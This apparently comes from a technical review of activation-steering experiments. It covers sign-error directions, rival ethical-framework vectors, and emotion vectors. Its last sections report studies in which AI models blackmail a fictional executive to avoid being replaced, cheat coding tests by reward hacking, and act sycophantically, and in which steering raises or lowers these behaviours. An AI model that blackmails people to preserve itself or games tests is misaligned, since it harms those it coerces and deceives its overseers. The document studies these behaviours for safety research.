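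The total of 23 therefore combines different kinds of success. Three of the passes were for correctly predicting that Phi-4 would barely respond. One prediction passed even though 92% of Phi-4's integral errors peaked late in the network, below the 95% threshold, because a rule fixed in advance pooled the two tasks.

### Held-out flips in four models

At dose 3, steering flipped the following shares of wrong minus signs in the held-out data:

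| Model | Determinants | Integrals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Qwen | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Mistral | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Llama | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Phi-4 | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |

The study's headline result is Llama's rate of 13 of 14, the highest of ten rates. The 95% interval runs from about 69% to 99%, which excludes a small effect but leaves the size uncertain. Pooling the discovery and held-out cases gives Llama a rate of 21 of 26, or 81%, on integrals.

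Larger steering doses flipped more signs. Of Llama's 163 held-out determinant errors whose written sign led before steering, the sign flipped in 14 at dose 1, 32 at dose 2 and 71 at dose 3. These counts include wrong plus signs.

Random directions of matched size flipped 1 of 923 wrong minus signs in the pooled data. This rules out general disturbance as the explanation, but random directions are a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the line between "+" and "−", so it has little immediate effect on the choice between them.

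Both of Gemma's rates and Qwen's rate on determinants are less reliable than the table suggests. The preregistration named layers 55 and 58 for Gemma, but the main steering results use layers 58 and 60, which had been the strongest on the held-out data. Selection may therefore have somewhat inflated Gemma's rates.

For Qwen, a filter fixed in advance removed 48 of the 73 wrong minus signs in the held-out determinants. It excluded cases whose lead was largest in the first few layers, because they were assumed to have no late decision to steer. But the researchers' follow-up found that Qwen's early peaks come from the token before the sign, whose stored vector favours minus. In every such case they could check, the early lead vanished and the model settled on its sign near the end of the network. The filter therefore probably removed many cases that belonged in the test.

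### Why Phi-4 resisted

The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to the residual stream at every layer, and located each decision at the layer where the written sign's lead was largest. They found this peak in the last quarter of the network for 97% of Phi-4's determinant errors and 100% of its integral errors, counting only errors where the written sign led by at least 2 logits at the last layer. This was the best result of the five models. The 92% compared with the pass mark covers all held-out integral errors, including those with smaller leads. Yet in the pooled data, steering flipped only 6 of 173 wrong minus signs in determinants and 4 of 108 in integrals.

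Steering lowered Phi-4's lead on determinants by an average of 8.8 logits, almost twice the 4.5 logits in Llama, where it flipped 35% of the signs. But Phi-4 began with a much larger lead. Its median on determinants in the discovery data was 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 0.5 to 7.5 in the other models.

A lead of 17.8 logits means odds of about 54 million to one in favour of the written sign. Steering at dose 3 left about 58% of the lead, or odds of around 30,000 to one, so the model would still write the same sign. The only two discovery cases that flipped had the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75 logits.

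The push towards the sign in Phi-4 also comes from about 15 MLP layers. The two steered layers supplied only 19% of the total MLP push on determinants and 26% on integrals. Ablating the 15 largest contributors together lowered the average lead by just 1.34 logits on determinants and raised it by 2.23 on integrals.

The researchers attribute this to redundancy, where the rest of the network compensates for whatever is missing. However, their ablation replaced each layer's output with an average, and an average over examples that mostly contain minus signs would still push towards minus. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the related point that an ablation removes a different amount of a signal from each prompt, so its result is one point on a dose-response curve.

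Ahmad and colleagues also offer another account of apparent compensation. In four models judging whether statements were true, they gradually reversed the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Most of these had already been opposing the signal, so weakening it also weakened the opposition, and nothing had to switch on to repair the damage. Nobody has tested whether this happens in Phi-4.

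Redundancy can also hide a component's role in other ways. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that ablating components one at a time cannot distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore remove the main components first, then measure how much more each remaining one matters. Steering can also fail because it is applied to too few layers. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering one layer faded within a few layers, while steering a range of layers changed the output.

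Phi-4 does respond to extreme doses. In the discovery data, a dose of 12 at a single layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and the same dose at a different layer flipped 29 of 40 integral errors. The direction can therefore influence Phi-4's choice of sign, and the null result applies to doses up to 3.

The researchers also suggest that layers that strengthen whichever sign the model already favours are harder to steer than layers that always push towards minus. This explanation fits their data poorly, because Llama was among the easiest models to steer, even though its steered layer, 79, is their clearest example of a layer that strengthens the favoured sign.

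### Locating a decision and being able to change it

Earlier work had already found a gap between locating a computation in a model and changing its result. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) examined 652 facts in the model GPT-J. They measured how much information each layer held about each fact, then edited the weights of different layers to replace the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and knowing where each fact was located added only 0.1 percentage points.

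A similar gap can appear with steering. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), Wang, Dang and colleagues used a model that takes text, sound and images. At the layer where a probe best recognised emotions, adding a vector for joy raised the measured joy in the output by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, as much as a random vector did. Adding vectors at four earlier layers raised it by 0.55. Wang and colleagues call this a 26-fold gap, but it compares one layer with four. Steering a single earlier layer raised joy by 0.15, with an interval that just includes zero.

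Some ways of locating a concept do predict how well steering works. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens to measure how often each layer already favoured the correct next word. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the best layer's score correlated strongly with steering success, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Billa argues that a vector works best when it points towards the intended word in the output matrix. The sign direction is constructed to point that way, but the Phi-4 result shows that good alignment is not enough when the lead is very large.

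The sign study's measure of location is also loose, because it records when the lead peaks and barely reflects how many layers produce it. The last quarter of Phi-4 contains ten layers, so a sign can count as perfectly located even if many layers contribute to it. A layer-by-layer breakdown of the push showed Phi-4's unusual spread and, together with the size of the lead, would have been a better warning than the timing of the peak.

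### A direction for "minus", not for "error"

The researchers also applied the same steering to signs that were already correct. The table gives pooled results for determinants at dose 3, except that Llama's errors are all held-out cases.

| Model | Wrong minus flipped | Wrong plus flipped | Correct minus broken | Correct plus broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11 of 39 | 0 of 104 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 29 |
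| Gemma | 33 of 84 | 2 of 131 | 74 of 126 | 6 of 62 |
| Llama | 42 of 121 | 29 of 68 | 131 of 138 | 0 of 72 |
| Mistral | 62 of 185 | 21 of 38 | 92 of 147 | 42 of 53 |
| Phi-4 | 6 of 173 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 176 | 1 of 23 |

In Llama, steering broke 95% of the correct minus signs and none of the correct plus signs, but it flipped only 35% of the wrong minus signs. Across all of Llama's determinants, it corrected 62 errors and broke 131 correct signs. The direction represents "minus", and nothing in these results suggests that it distinguishes wrong minus signs from correct ones.

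If the researchers had steered only the wrong minus signs, they could easily have reported a direction for mathematical errors, supported by held-out data, a matched random direction and a flip rate as high as 93%. Steering the correct minus signs too revealed the problem because it separated the direction's two possible meanings, just as new answer letters separated meaning from format in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

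"Minus" describes the effect well in Qwen and Gemma, where steering left nearly all plus signs alone, but not in every model. In Llama, steering also turned 29 wrong plus signs into minus signs. This can happen because a dose of 3 reverses the layer's contribution, so a layer that pushes towards plus pushes towards minus instead. Llama's correct plus signs may have survived because its correct answers had a larger median lead, 26 logits compared with 7 for its errors. In Mistral, steering broke most correct signs of both kinds, so it works more like a general reversal of the model's choice.

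### One token in a replay

All the main results concern a single token in a solution that the model had already written. They don't show whether a model would reach the right answer if it continued from the corrected sign. The researchers also let steered models write freely, and a small sample agreed with the replay results. But at high doses the solutions often ended without a readable final answer, so the researchers could not score enough of them to measure the effect.

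In the replay, the researchers also knew which sign was wrong and steered only at that position. Someone using the vector on a new problem would have to find the error first or steer at every sign, and in Llama, steering at every sign would reverse most of the correct minus signs.

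## Vectors for rival ethical frameworks that do the same thing

In the study of sign errors, steering correct signs as well as wrong ones could expose a mislabelled direction. Styles of reasoning are harder to separate because they overlap. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both say not to deceive a friend, the Kantian because deception uses a person merely as a means and the utilitarian because the lie would do more harm than good. A steering vector named after one of these frameworks has to change the reasons a response gives, favouring one kind of reason over the other.

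Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built vectors for Kantian deontology, in which an act is right or wrong because of the rule behind it, and for act utilitarianism, in which only the act's effect on welfare matters. They used each vector as the control for the other. In three models, the two vectors had nearly the same effect, while a written instruction moved responses almost entirely from one framework to the other.

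### What a comparison with a random vector misses

A common way to build such a vector is to take the model's activations under an instruction to reason as a Kantian and subtract its activations under a neutral instruction. The resulting vector reflects both the use of an ethical framework and the choice of Kantianism in particular. If the use of a framework accounts for most of the vector, steering makes responses more like ethical theory in general, and their utilitarian score rises along with their Kantian score.

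Comparing steered with unsteered responses cannot reveal this, and neither can a random vector, because it encodes no request. Shan's wrong-operation vector showed how much a random control can miss, and *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a more extreme case. In a Qwen model, the vector built for the target task had an effect of 0.544 and a random vector of equal length had an effect of 0.175, but three other non-random vectors had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. In a Llama model, the target vector had a far larger effect than any of its rivals, so the problem does not arise in every model.

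Most work on moral reasoning lacks this comparison. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, found a direction that separates questions about rules from questions about consequences. Adding it shifted the model's verdicts by 1.7 logits on average, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for two random vectors, but Shi did not test a vector for a competing framing. Shi reports that steering with one sign of the direction made "acceptable" more likely regardless of the framing or the correct answer, so a general push towards acceptance could explain part of the effect. Shi argues against this explanation because, in a small test, steering changed three of ten answers to rule-framed questions and none of ten to consequence-framed ones. However, the logits for the consequence-framed questions still moved by 2.6 on average, and Shi acknowledges that the model may have been too confident in those answers for steering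 to change them.

The choice of measure can also hide a shared effect. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) edited Llama 2, raising its share of utilitarian responses from 61% to 84%; the opposite edit lowered the share to 18%. They counted a response as utilitarian if it named only utilitarianism. This measure cannot detect when a response applies both frameworks more strongly, or when it names a framework without using it.

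Goyal and Daumé's *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* distinguishes efficacy (whether steering changes the target behaviour) from specificity (whether it leaves everything else unchanged). It divides specificity into three kinds: preserving general abilities, preserving related behaviours, and preserving those related behaviours when the inputs are unusual or hostile. Rival frameworks need a different comparison, because a good Kantian vector should also change the utilitarian score, either lowering it or at least raising it less than the utilitarian vector does.

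### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun took moral dilemmas from two published collections and kept 64 for building vectors, four for development and eight for the held-out test. They used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B. For each of the 64 dilemmas, they recorded the activations at layer 20 of 32 under a neutral instruction and under an instruction that named and defined a framework. They turned the differences between the two sets of activations into unit vectors using three methods (the mean difference, the first principal component and a probe). Combining the three methods with two frameworks, two sources, two samples and two positions for the instruction gave 48 vectors per model.

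A larger model, Qwen3.5 27B, scored every response on both frameworks. For each framework, it gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: the standard the response used, the application of that standard to the situation, and the support it gave the conclusion. A response got no points just for naming Kant. The framework's score is the sum divided by six.

Write K(v) and U(v) for the Kantian and utilitarian scores under a vector v, and K(0) and U(0) for the unsteered scores. The selectivity of the Kantian vector is how much more it raises its own score than the rival's:

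selectivity(v_K) = [K(v_K) − K(0)] − [U(v_K) − U(0)]

Specificity stays with one score and compares the two vectors:

specificity for K = K(v_K) − K(v_U)

specificity for U = U(v_U) − U(v_K)

The test uses the average of the two specificities. The following scores are invented:

| Condition | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kantian vector | 0.70 | 0.64 |
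| Utilitarian vector | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The vectors raise the scores on their own targets by 0.20 and 0.18, but the rival vector would also have produced most of each gain. The specificity is 0.70 − 0.66 = 0.04 for the Kantian score and 0.68 − 0.64 = 0.04 for the utilitarian one. Comparison with a random vector that changed nothing would make both vectors look more successful. The two selectivities, 0.06 and 0.02, also average 0.04. Average specificity and average selectivity are always equal because the unsteered scores cancel.

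Averaging the specificities for the two frameworks cancels differences in the vectors' overall strength. If the Kantian vector raised both scores by 0.20 and the utilitarian vector raised both by 0.10, the specificities would be 0.10 and −0.10, and their average would be zero. The cancellation is incomplete when one score also responds more than the other. If the utilitarian score moved only half as much, the average would be 0.025 even though neither vector favoured its own framework.

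### Half a rubric point

Xu and Sun set the margin at 1/12, or about 0.083. One rubric point is 1/6 of the scale, so the margin is half a point, equivalent to one extra point in every second response. Their separate rule for a useful vector requires at least the same gain. An instruction in the prompt separated the frameworks by 0.74 to 0.98, roughly ten times the margin.

They averaged the results for each dilemma and treated the dilemma as the unit of analysis. They computed the confidence interval with a bootstrap, resampling the dilemmas with replacement 10,000 times and recalculating the average each time. A combination of model, method and dose counts as below the margin if the one-sided 95% upper bound is under 1/12 and a sign-flip test gives the same result.

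To do the sign-flip test by hand, one subtracts 1/12 from each of the eight values. If the true effect were exactly 1/12 and the values scattered symmetrically around it, each remainder would be as likely to be negative as positive. Eight remainders have 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of signs, and the p-value is the share of patterns whose average is at least as low as the observed average. When all eight values are below the 1/12 margin, only the observed pattern qualifies, so p = 1/256, or about 0.004, the smallest value the test can produce.

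The other two verdicts are "framework-specific" and "undetermined", which covers every result that fits no other verdict. A framework-specific verdict requires an average specificity of at least 1/12, a 95% interval above zero, and a sign-flip result that survives correction for six combinations per model, meaning the best combination must have a p-value below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. A test with eight dilemmas can reach that threshold, but with six the smallest possible p-value would be 1/64, so no vector could have passed.

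These rules require stronger evidence to conclude that a framework-specific effect is absent than to conclude that it is present. A combination counts as below the margin only if the upper bound of its interval is below the margin, but it can count as framework-specific even if its interval extends well below 1/12.

In the first held-out set, the bootstrap makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.4, because Xu and Sun resampled within four groups of dilemmas and each group contains only two. Correcting for this would raise the upper bound for the mean-difference vectors at the higher dose in Llama from 0.054 to roughly 0.063, which is still under the margin.

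### Three settings that passed once

Xu and Sun also applied a usefulness rule, which concerns one vector and its own target. To pass, a vector must

- raise its framework's score, and the points for applying the framework, by at least 1/12 over the unsteered response;
- beat matched random vectors by at least 1/24;
- lower factual fidelity and coherence by no more than 0.05, with a decrease in at most a tenth of responses;
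- add no more than two percentage points of refusals.

This is a demanding rule by the standards of the field, with a minimum effect size, a control vector and limits on damage. Three settings met it on the four development dilemmas. None met it on the eight held-out ones, and all three gains changed sign:

| Model | Gain on development dilemmas | Gain on held-out dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | +0.09 | −0.07 |
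| OLMo | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Qwen | +0.10 | −0.02 |

Of the experiments in this reference, this one shows most clearly why the held-out score has to come from fresh data. Unlike Raj's contrastive vectors, the winning vectors only just cleared the threshold in development, on four dilemmas, after a choice among two frameworks, three methods and several doses. A researcher who stopped there could have reported three useful ethical steering vectors, even though each one lowered the score it was supposed to raise when tested on fresh data.

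These three settings already had near-zero specificity on the development dilemmas, so comparing each vector with its rival would have given a warning before anyone used the held-out data.

### Instructions as the yardstick

Xu and Sun used written instructions as a positive control. These should raise the requested framework's score and lower the rival's. One instruction only named the framework, and the other also defined it.

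| Model | Selectivity of naming the framework | Selectivity of defining it | Largest upper bound for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| OLMo | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Qwen | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

All 18 steering combinations, six in each of three models, fell below the margin. In Llama, even the most favourable upper bound was less than a tenth of the effect of naming the framework.

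Prompting is a hard baseline to beat on other tasks too. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make two Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their responses, using a set of 500 concepts. They chose each vector's dose on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. The score ranged from 0 to 2 and combined the concept's presence, fluency and attention to the request. Prompting averaged 0.894, their best trained vector 0.543 and a simple mean-difference vector 0.239. AxBench does not check whether a vector for one concept also promotes related concepts, so these scores measure only efficacy.

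Newer steering methods have narrowed the gap with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (*Steer Like the LLM*, 2026) found that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, unlike a vector added equally at every token. They trained interventions that vary in strength from token to token, and the best of these compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. Nobody has run the competing-target test on such interventions.

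### The same response, word for word

One of Xu and Sun's checks doesn't need a judge. Under greedy decoding, the same vector and prompt always produce the same response. If the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produce identical text, any consistent judge must give both responses the same scores.

At the lower dose, the two mean-difference vectors produced the same response for 20% of matched pairs in Llama, 19% in OLMo and 59% in Qwen. At the higher dose, the shares were 5%, 8% and 31%. In Llama and OLMo, almost all of these shared responses differed from the unsteered one, so two supposedly opposed vectors had changed the response in the same way. In Qwen, most of them were identical to the unsteered response, so neither vector had changed it. The two instructions never produced the same response.

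This check puts only a weak bound on specificity, since if 5% of pairs are identical, the other 95% could in principle differ completely. It is still useful because the judge's errors cannot affect it.

In one held-out case, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either discuss it and follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered response scored 0.83 for both the Kantian and utilitarian frameworks. When instructed to reason as a Kantian, the model gave a response that scored 1.00 for the Kantian framework and 0.00 for the utilitarian one, and it explained its answer in terms of universal laws and treating the student as a means. With the Kantian vector, the model changed "procedures" to "policies" and rewrote a sentence or two about fairness, but both scores stayed at 0.83, as they did with the utilitarian vector.

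Xu and Sun repeated the test of the mean-difference vectors at the higher dose on two more sets, of 8 and 16 dilemmas. Over all 32 dilemmas, the average specificity was 0.021 in Llama, 0.012 in OLMo and 0.001 in Qwen, with upper bounds of 0.035, 0.028 and 0.012. Llama's 95% interval runs from 0.006 to 0.037, so its two vectors probably have slightly different effects. This result would pass a significance test against zero, although the difference is about a fortieth of what prompting achieves.

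Their prediction that both vectors would move both scores in the same direction held only in part for these sets. On the last set, the average changes in Llama were all within 0.03 of zero, too small to have a clear direction. This points to a limit of the main experiment, whose largest dose was only a sixth to a half of the natural length (the length of the average activation difference that the defined instruction produces). Two vectors that hardly change the scores will look interchangeable whatever they represent, so the stronger tests matter more than they might seem to from the count of 18 alone.

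### The request inside both vectors

The geometry of the vectors offers an explanation that does not depend on dose. Any two vectors can be split into a shared part and a specific part:

s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2

so that v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d. For unit vectors with cosine similarity c, the specific part accounts for (1 − c)/2 of the squared length. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had a cosine of 0.85 to 0.90, which leaves 5% to 8% for the part that distinguishes them.

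If small changes in activation have proportional effects, the specificity of the pair equals √((1 − c)/2) times the selectivity of an equally large push along d. When the cosine c is 0.90, this factor is 0.22. The vectors point mostly in a shared direction, so nearly four fifths of the possible effect is lost.

To find out what the shared part represents, Xu and Sun recorded activations while the model was instructed to apply an ethical framework, without being told which one. The resulting shift in activations resembled the shared part more closely than did the shift caused by a non-moral paragraph of the same length as the framework definitions. Vectors for virtue ethics and two versions of social contract theory had the same component. Instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective had largely the same component too, and their shared part had a cosine of about 0.7 with the ethical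 one. "Apply some framework" therefore seems a better name for the shared part than "be ethical".

When added alone at its natural length, the shared part moved responses towards Kantian reasoning with a seventh to a third of prompting's selectivity. A random vector of the same length had about a tenth of prompting's selectivity, because disturbances of that size lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. The shared part's effect was clearly larger than the random vector's only in OLMo.

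One remedy is to discard s and steer along d. At its natural length, d recovered about a tenth of prompting's selectivity, no more than a random vector did. Lengthening d raised this to between a quarter and two fifths within the limits on coherence and fidelity, while a random vector recovered at most an eighth. The models can therefore respond to the difference between the frameworks, but steering vectors built the usual way mostly obscure it.

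Xu and Sun took the activations of the last prompt token under each framework's instruction and inserted them at every layer of a run with the neutral instruction. This reproduced the probabilities of the first response token exactly, but the full responses showed at most 2% of prompting's selectivity. Later tokens in a prompted run can still attend to the framework's instruction, which the patched run does not contain.

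Even a low cosine would not have guaranteed that each vector had its own effect. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built vectors for five traits of an AI agent, such as persistence and caution about risk. The vectors were almost perpendicular, with no cosine above 0.09, but all five mainly made the agent act independently instead of asking the user. None had its largest effect on its own trait. Some of Yap's measures come from the same count of questions to the user, which exaggerates the overlap, and most of the vectors act at different layers, which makes their cosines less meaningful. Still, the result is a reason to compare rival vectors by their effects as well as their angles.

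### Tones as a calibration

Prompting shows that the judge can tell the frameworks apart, but not that a vector added at one layer could pass the test. To check this, Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, using the same kind of contrast with a neutral instruction. These two vectors had a cosine of only 0.2 to 0.5, so they had less in common than the framework vectors did.

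The tone vectors separated the tones in all three models when scaled to twice their natural length. The framework results in the table are for mean-difference vectors, also scaled to twice their natural length.

| Model | Specificity of the tone pair (95% interval) | Specificity of the framework pair (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.46) | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) |
| OLMo | 0.22 (0.14 to 0.32) | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) |
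| Qwen | 0.28 (0.18 to 0.38) | 0.05 (0.00 to 0.11) |

All three tone intervals lie wholly above 1/12 with scores from either judge. The pairs recovered between a quarter and four tenths of the effect of a tone instruction. This shows that single-layer vectors don't always fail, so a general failure of the method can't explain the result for ethical frameworks.

The calibration is incomplete, however. In OLMo the two pairs differ by 0.08, with a standard error of about 0.055 if the estimates are independent, so the contrast between tones and frameworks is not clear there. Xu and Sun also did not test tone vectors at the main experiment's doses, which were a sixth to a half of natural length. At natural length the tone pairs had specificities of 0.05, 0.17 and 0.11. If these shrank in proportion to the dose, even the tone vectors would mostly miss the margin at the main experiment's doses.

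### Exceptions at other layers and doses

The stronger framework edits gave less uniform results. Xu and Sun tested four matched pairs at layer 20, at their natural length or twice that, in each of three models. Of the 12 results, three fell below the margin, seven were undetermined and two reached it. The two that reached it both came from OLMo. They were 0.12, for vectors built from instructions that only name the framework, and the 0.14 in the table above, where the edit broke the limits on quality.

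Specificity was positive in these cases even though not every vector promoted its own framework. The utilitarian vector lowered the utilitarian score, so the advice was less utilitarian than it was without steering. The Kantian vector lowered that score further, and the difference counts in favour of specificity.

The main experiment added vectors only at layer 20. In a further test of 24 combinations of layer, dose and model, one reached the margin, at layer 26 in Llama, with a specificity of 0.09 and an interval from 0.03 to 0.16. Only the Kantian vector produced this effect. The result at layer 24 was undetermined and those at layers 28 and 30 were below the margin, so the layer 26 result may be the one chance success that a search of this size tends to produce. Adding vectors at three layers together gave a specificity of 0.16 in OLMo but badly reduced coherence and fidelity, and the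 other two models stayed below the margin.

There is strong evidence that these vectors are a poor substitute for an instruction, since no framework pair had much more than a sixth of prompting's selectivity. The claim that the vectors are interchangeable with one another is well supported only at low steering strengths. At higher strengths, eight dilemmas were too few to settle most of the comparisons.

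### Two judges and the Kantian score

Claude Opus 4.6 served as a second judge and scored 720 of the held-out responses from each model. Its utilitarian scores correlated with the first judge's at 0.43 to 0.68, but its Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34. Its Kantian scores were also lower by 0.26 to 0.39 on average, at least three times the margin. The first judge may be too generous. It gave OLMo's ordinary answer about the cheating student five of six Kantian points, though the answer mentions only honesty, fairness and possible harm.

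If one judge scores higher than the other by a constant amount, that difference cancels when the test compares two vectors, and both judges reached the same verdicts on the combinations they shared. But a judge that detects only part of a real difference makes rival vectors look more alike than they are, which favours Xu and Sun's conclusion. The prompting results show that the judge can detect a change across most of the scale, but not whether it can detect a change of half a point. When Xu and Sun checked the judge with altered responses, it gave no credit for names alone or for reasoning about a different situation. They did not collect independent human ratings, which would be the most direct way to find out whether readers can see a difference of 1/12 in Kantian reasoning.

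## Emotion directions, blackmail and cheating

Xu and Sun's tone vectors made a model's advice sound more optimistic or pessimistic. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the study behind Hollowell's 1-point floor, reports more serious changes from steering with emotions. When researchers steered an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation, it blackmailed a fictional executive much more often. The study gives good evidence that emotion vectors can change what a model does, but weaker evidence that the model relies on the same directions when nobody steers it.

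### Vectors built from stories

Anthropic's researchers listed 171 emotion words and had Claude write short stories in which characters experience each emotion. Hong (2026) reports in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* that the procedure called for 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, without naming the emotion. The researchers turned the stories into vectors by the method Hollowell later followed, using a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

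To check the vectors, the researchers measured their activation across a large collection of other documents. Each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. They also tested prompts that differ only in a number, such as the amount of Tylenol a user reports taking before asking for advice. As the dose rises to a life-threatening level, activation increases along the "afraid" direction and decreases along the "calm" direction, so the vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary.

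These checks show that the emotions can be decoded from text not used to build the vectors. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found similar structure in two open models. The correlation between the main axis of the emotion vectors and human ratings of pleasantness peaked at 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The team did not steer either model and named steering as the next step.

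### Steering preferences

Anthropic's first causal test measured Claude's preferences among 64 activities, which ranged from helpful tasks to defrauding elderly people. Claude chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They then steered with 35 of the emotion vectors at the tokens describing half of the activities. According to Hong, the dose was half the average length of the activations, much larger than the first doses in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, which were at most 8.6%.

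Hong's *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* reports that the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" vector.

General disturbance cannot easily explain opposite effects from vectors at the same dose. The researchers could also predict the pattern of effects without steering. The more an emotion's activation correlated with Claude's ordinary preferences, the more its vector raised an activity's rating (a correlation of 0.85 across the 35 emotions). However, the 35 vectors differ mainly in pleasantness, so they are not 35 independent tests. The result is better evidence that pleasantness affects the ratings than that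 each emotion has a separate effect.

### A replication that reversed the sign

Hong repeated this part of the study in Llama 3.1 8B. Anthropic had not released its code, and Hong had to fill in six details missing from the paper, including the settings of the Elo calculation, the exact layers steered and how the activities were divided into steered and control groups.

The vectors again predicted preferences, but steering had the opposite effect. The correlation was −0.962 instead of 0.85, and only 3 of 35 emotions moved preferences in the expected direction, against Hong's pass mark of 25. The reversed result still met a separate pass mark, which required only that the correlation's absolute value exceed 0.4.

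The changes were also tiny. Steering with "content" lowered ratings by 4.6 points, which would turn a 50/50 choice into a 49.3/50.7 one. A correlation close to 1 means that the effects are orderly, but these would still fall below almost any minimum effect size. Hong points out that Llama's ratings span a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but the shift from a positive emotion was about 46 times smaller than in Claude.

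Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, because positive emotions sharply lowered its ratings for unsafe activities. Yet in Hong's smaller pilot with the same model, all ten emotions had effects in the expected direction. Safety training cannot be the whole explanation if the direction of the effect depends on the version of the experiment.

### Blackmail and impossible coding tasks

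In the blackmail tests, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it with another AI system and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The early version of Sonnet 4.5 used the affair as leverage in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Anthropic says the released model rarely does this.

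The "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate, and the "calm" vector lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the rate as 72% when steering towards desperation and away from calm, and 0% when steering the opposite way.

The results for other emotions were less straightforward. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but stronger steering made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which is harmful but isn't blackmail. Steering away from nervousness also increased blackmail. A change in the blackmail rate therefore doesn't necessarily come from desperation, and a lower rate doesn't always mean better behaviour.

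Anthropic found a similar pattern in reward hacking, where a model passes a task's tests without solving the task. It gave Claude coding problems with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one example, "desperate" activation rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model's reasoning turned to cheating, and fell once the cheat passed the tests. Steering towards desperation increased cheating, and steering towards calm reduced it. Some responses steered towards desperation looked composed and methodical, while those steered away from calm contained outbursts in capital letters.

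For sycophancy, Goldenberg and Gross report that the emotion representations predicted the behaviour. Prediction alone would show only that information about sycophancy is decodable.

### What a fifty-point rise establishes

In its summary of the study, Anthropic mentions neither a minimum effect size nor scenarios reserved for a final test. A minimum would probably have made little difference for blackmail. Even with only 50 runs per condition, the 95% interval for the rise from 22% to 72% would be about 33 to 67 points, above any minimum discussed so far. The rise is also unlikely to be the result of trying many settings and picking the luckiest, since the best of 120 useless settings in the earlier example gained only 14 points.

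The vectors also came from stories rather than blackmail transcripts, so they could not have picked up quirks of those transcripts. The choice of "desperate" was less independent, because the researchers made it after seeing the vector's activation in the blackmail evaluation. But they then measured the effect of steering rather than activation, so this choice should not have inflated the result much.

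The rise is therefore strong evidence that this vector, at this strength, causes more blackmail in these scenarios. It does not show that desperation caused the 22% blackmail rate in the unsteered runs. Adding a large amount of a vector may push activations beyond their usual range, or trigger blackmail through a mechanism the model rarely uses on its own. The 0% result doesn't show it either, since adding calm could suppress blackmail that had nothing to do with desperation. A model may also recognise scenarios like these as tests, a problem discussed in the next section.

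### Gemma 3 12B: a readable choice and a desperate–calm vector

Two one-person studies of small open models provide independent evidence, but they deserve less weight because each covers a single model and many of their rates come from 50 responses or fewer.

The first used a similar blackmail scenario with Gemma 3 12B, which blackmailed in about two thirds of runs on an identical prompt. The researcher compared 83 blackmail runs with a matched set in which the model did not blackmail. When the model's reasoning first mentioned its leverage, no probe could reliably distinguish the two groups. By the end of the reasoning, a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of about 0.74.

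Steering against the direction that separated the groups hardly changed the blackmail rate, which stayed between 53% and 60% at the three layers tested. Ablating it at every layer cut the rate to zero, but only because all 15 responses were gibberish. Ablating random directions also broke the model in three of five attempts.

The researcher then built a "desperate versus calm" vector from 20 pairs of sentences describing the same situation with different emotions, and added it at layer 16:

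| Steering | Blackmail | Coherent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% |
| Calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, strength 2 | 0% | 0% |

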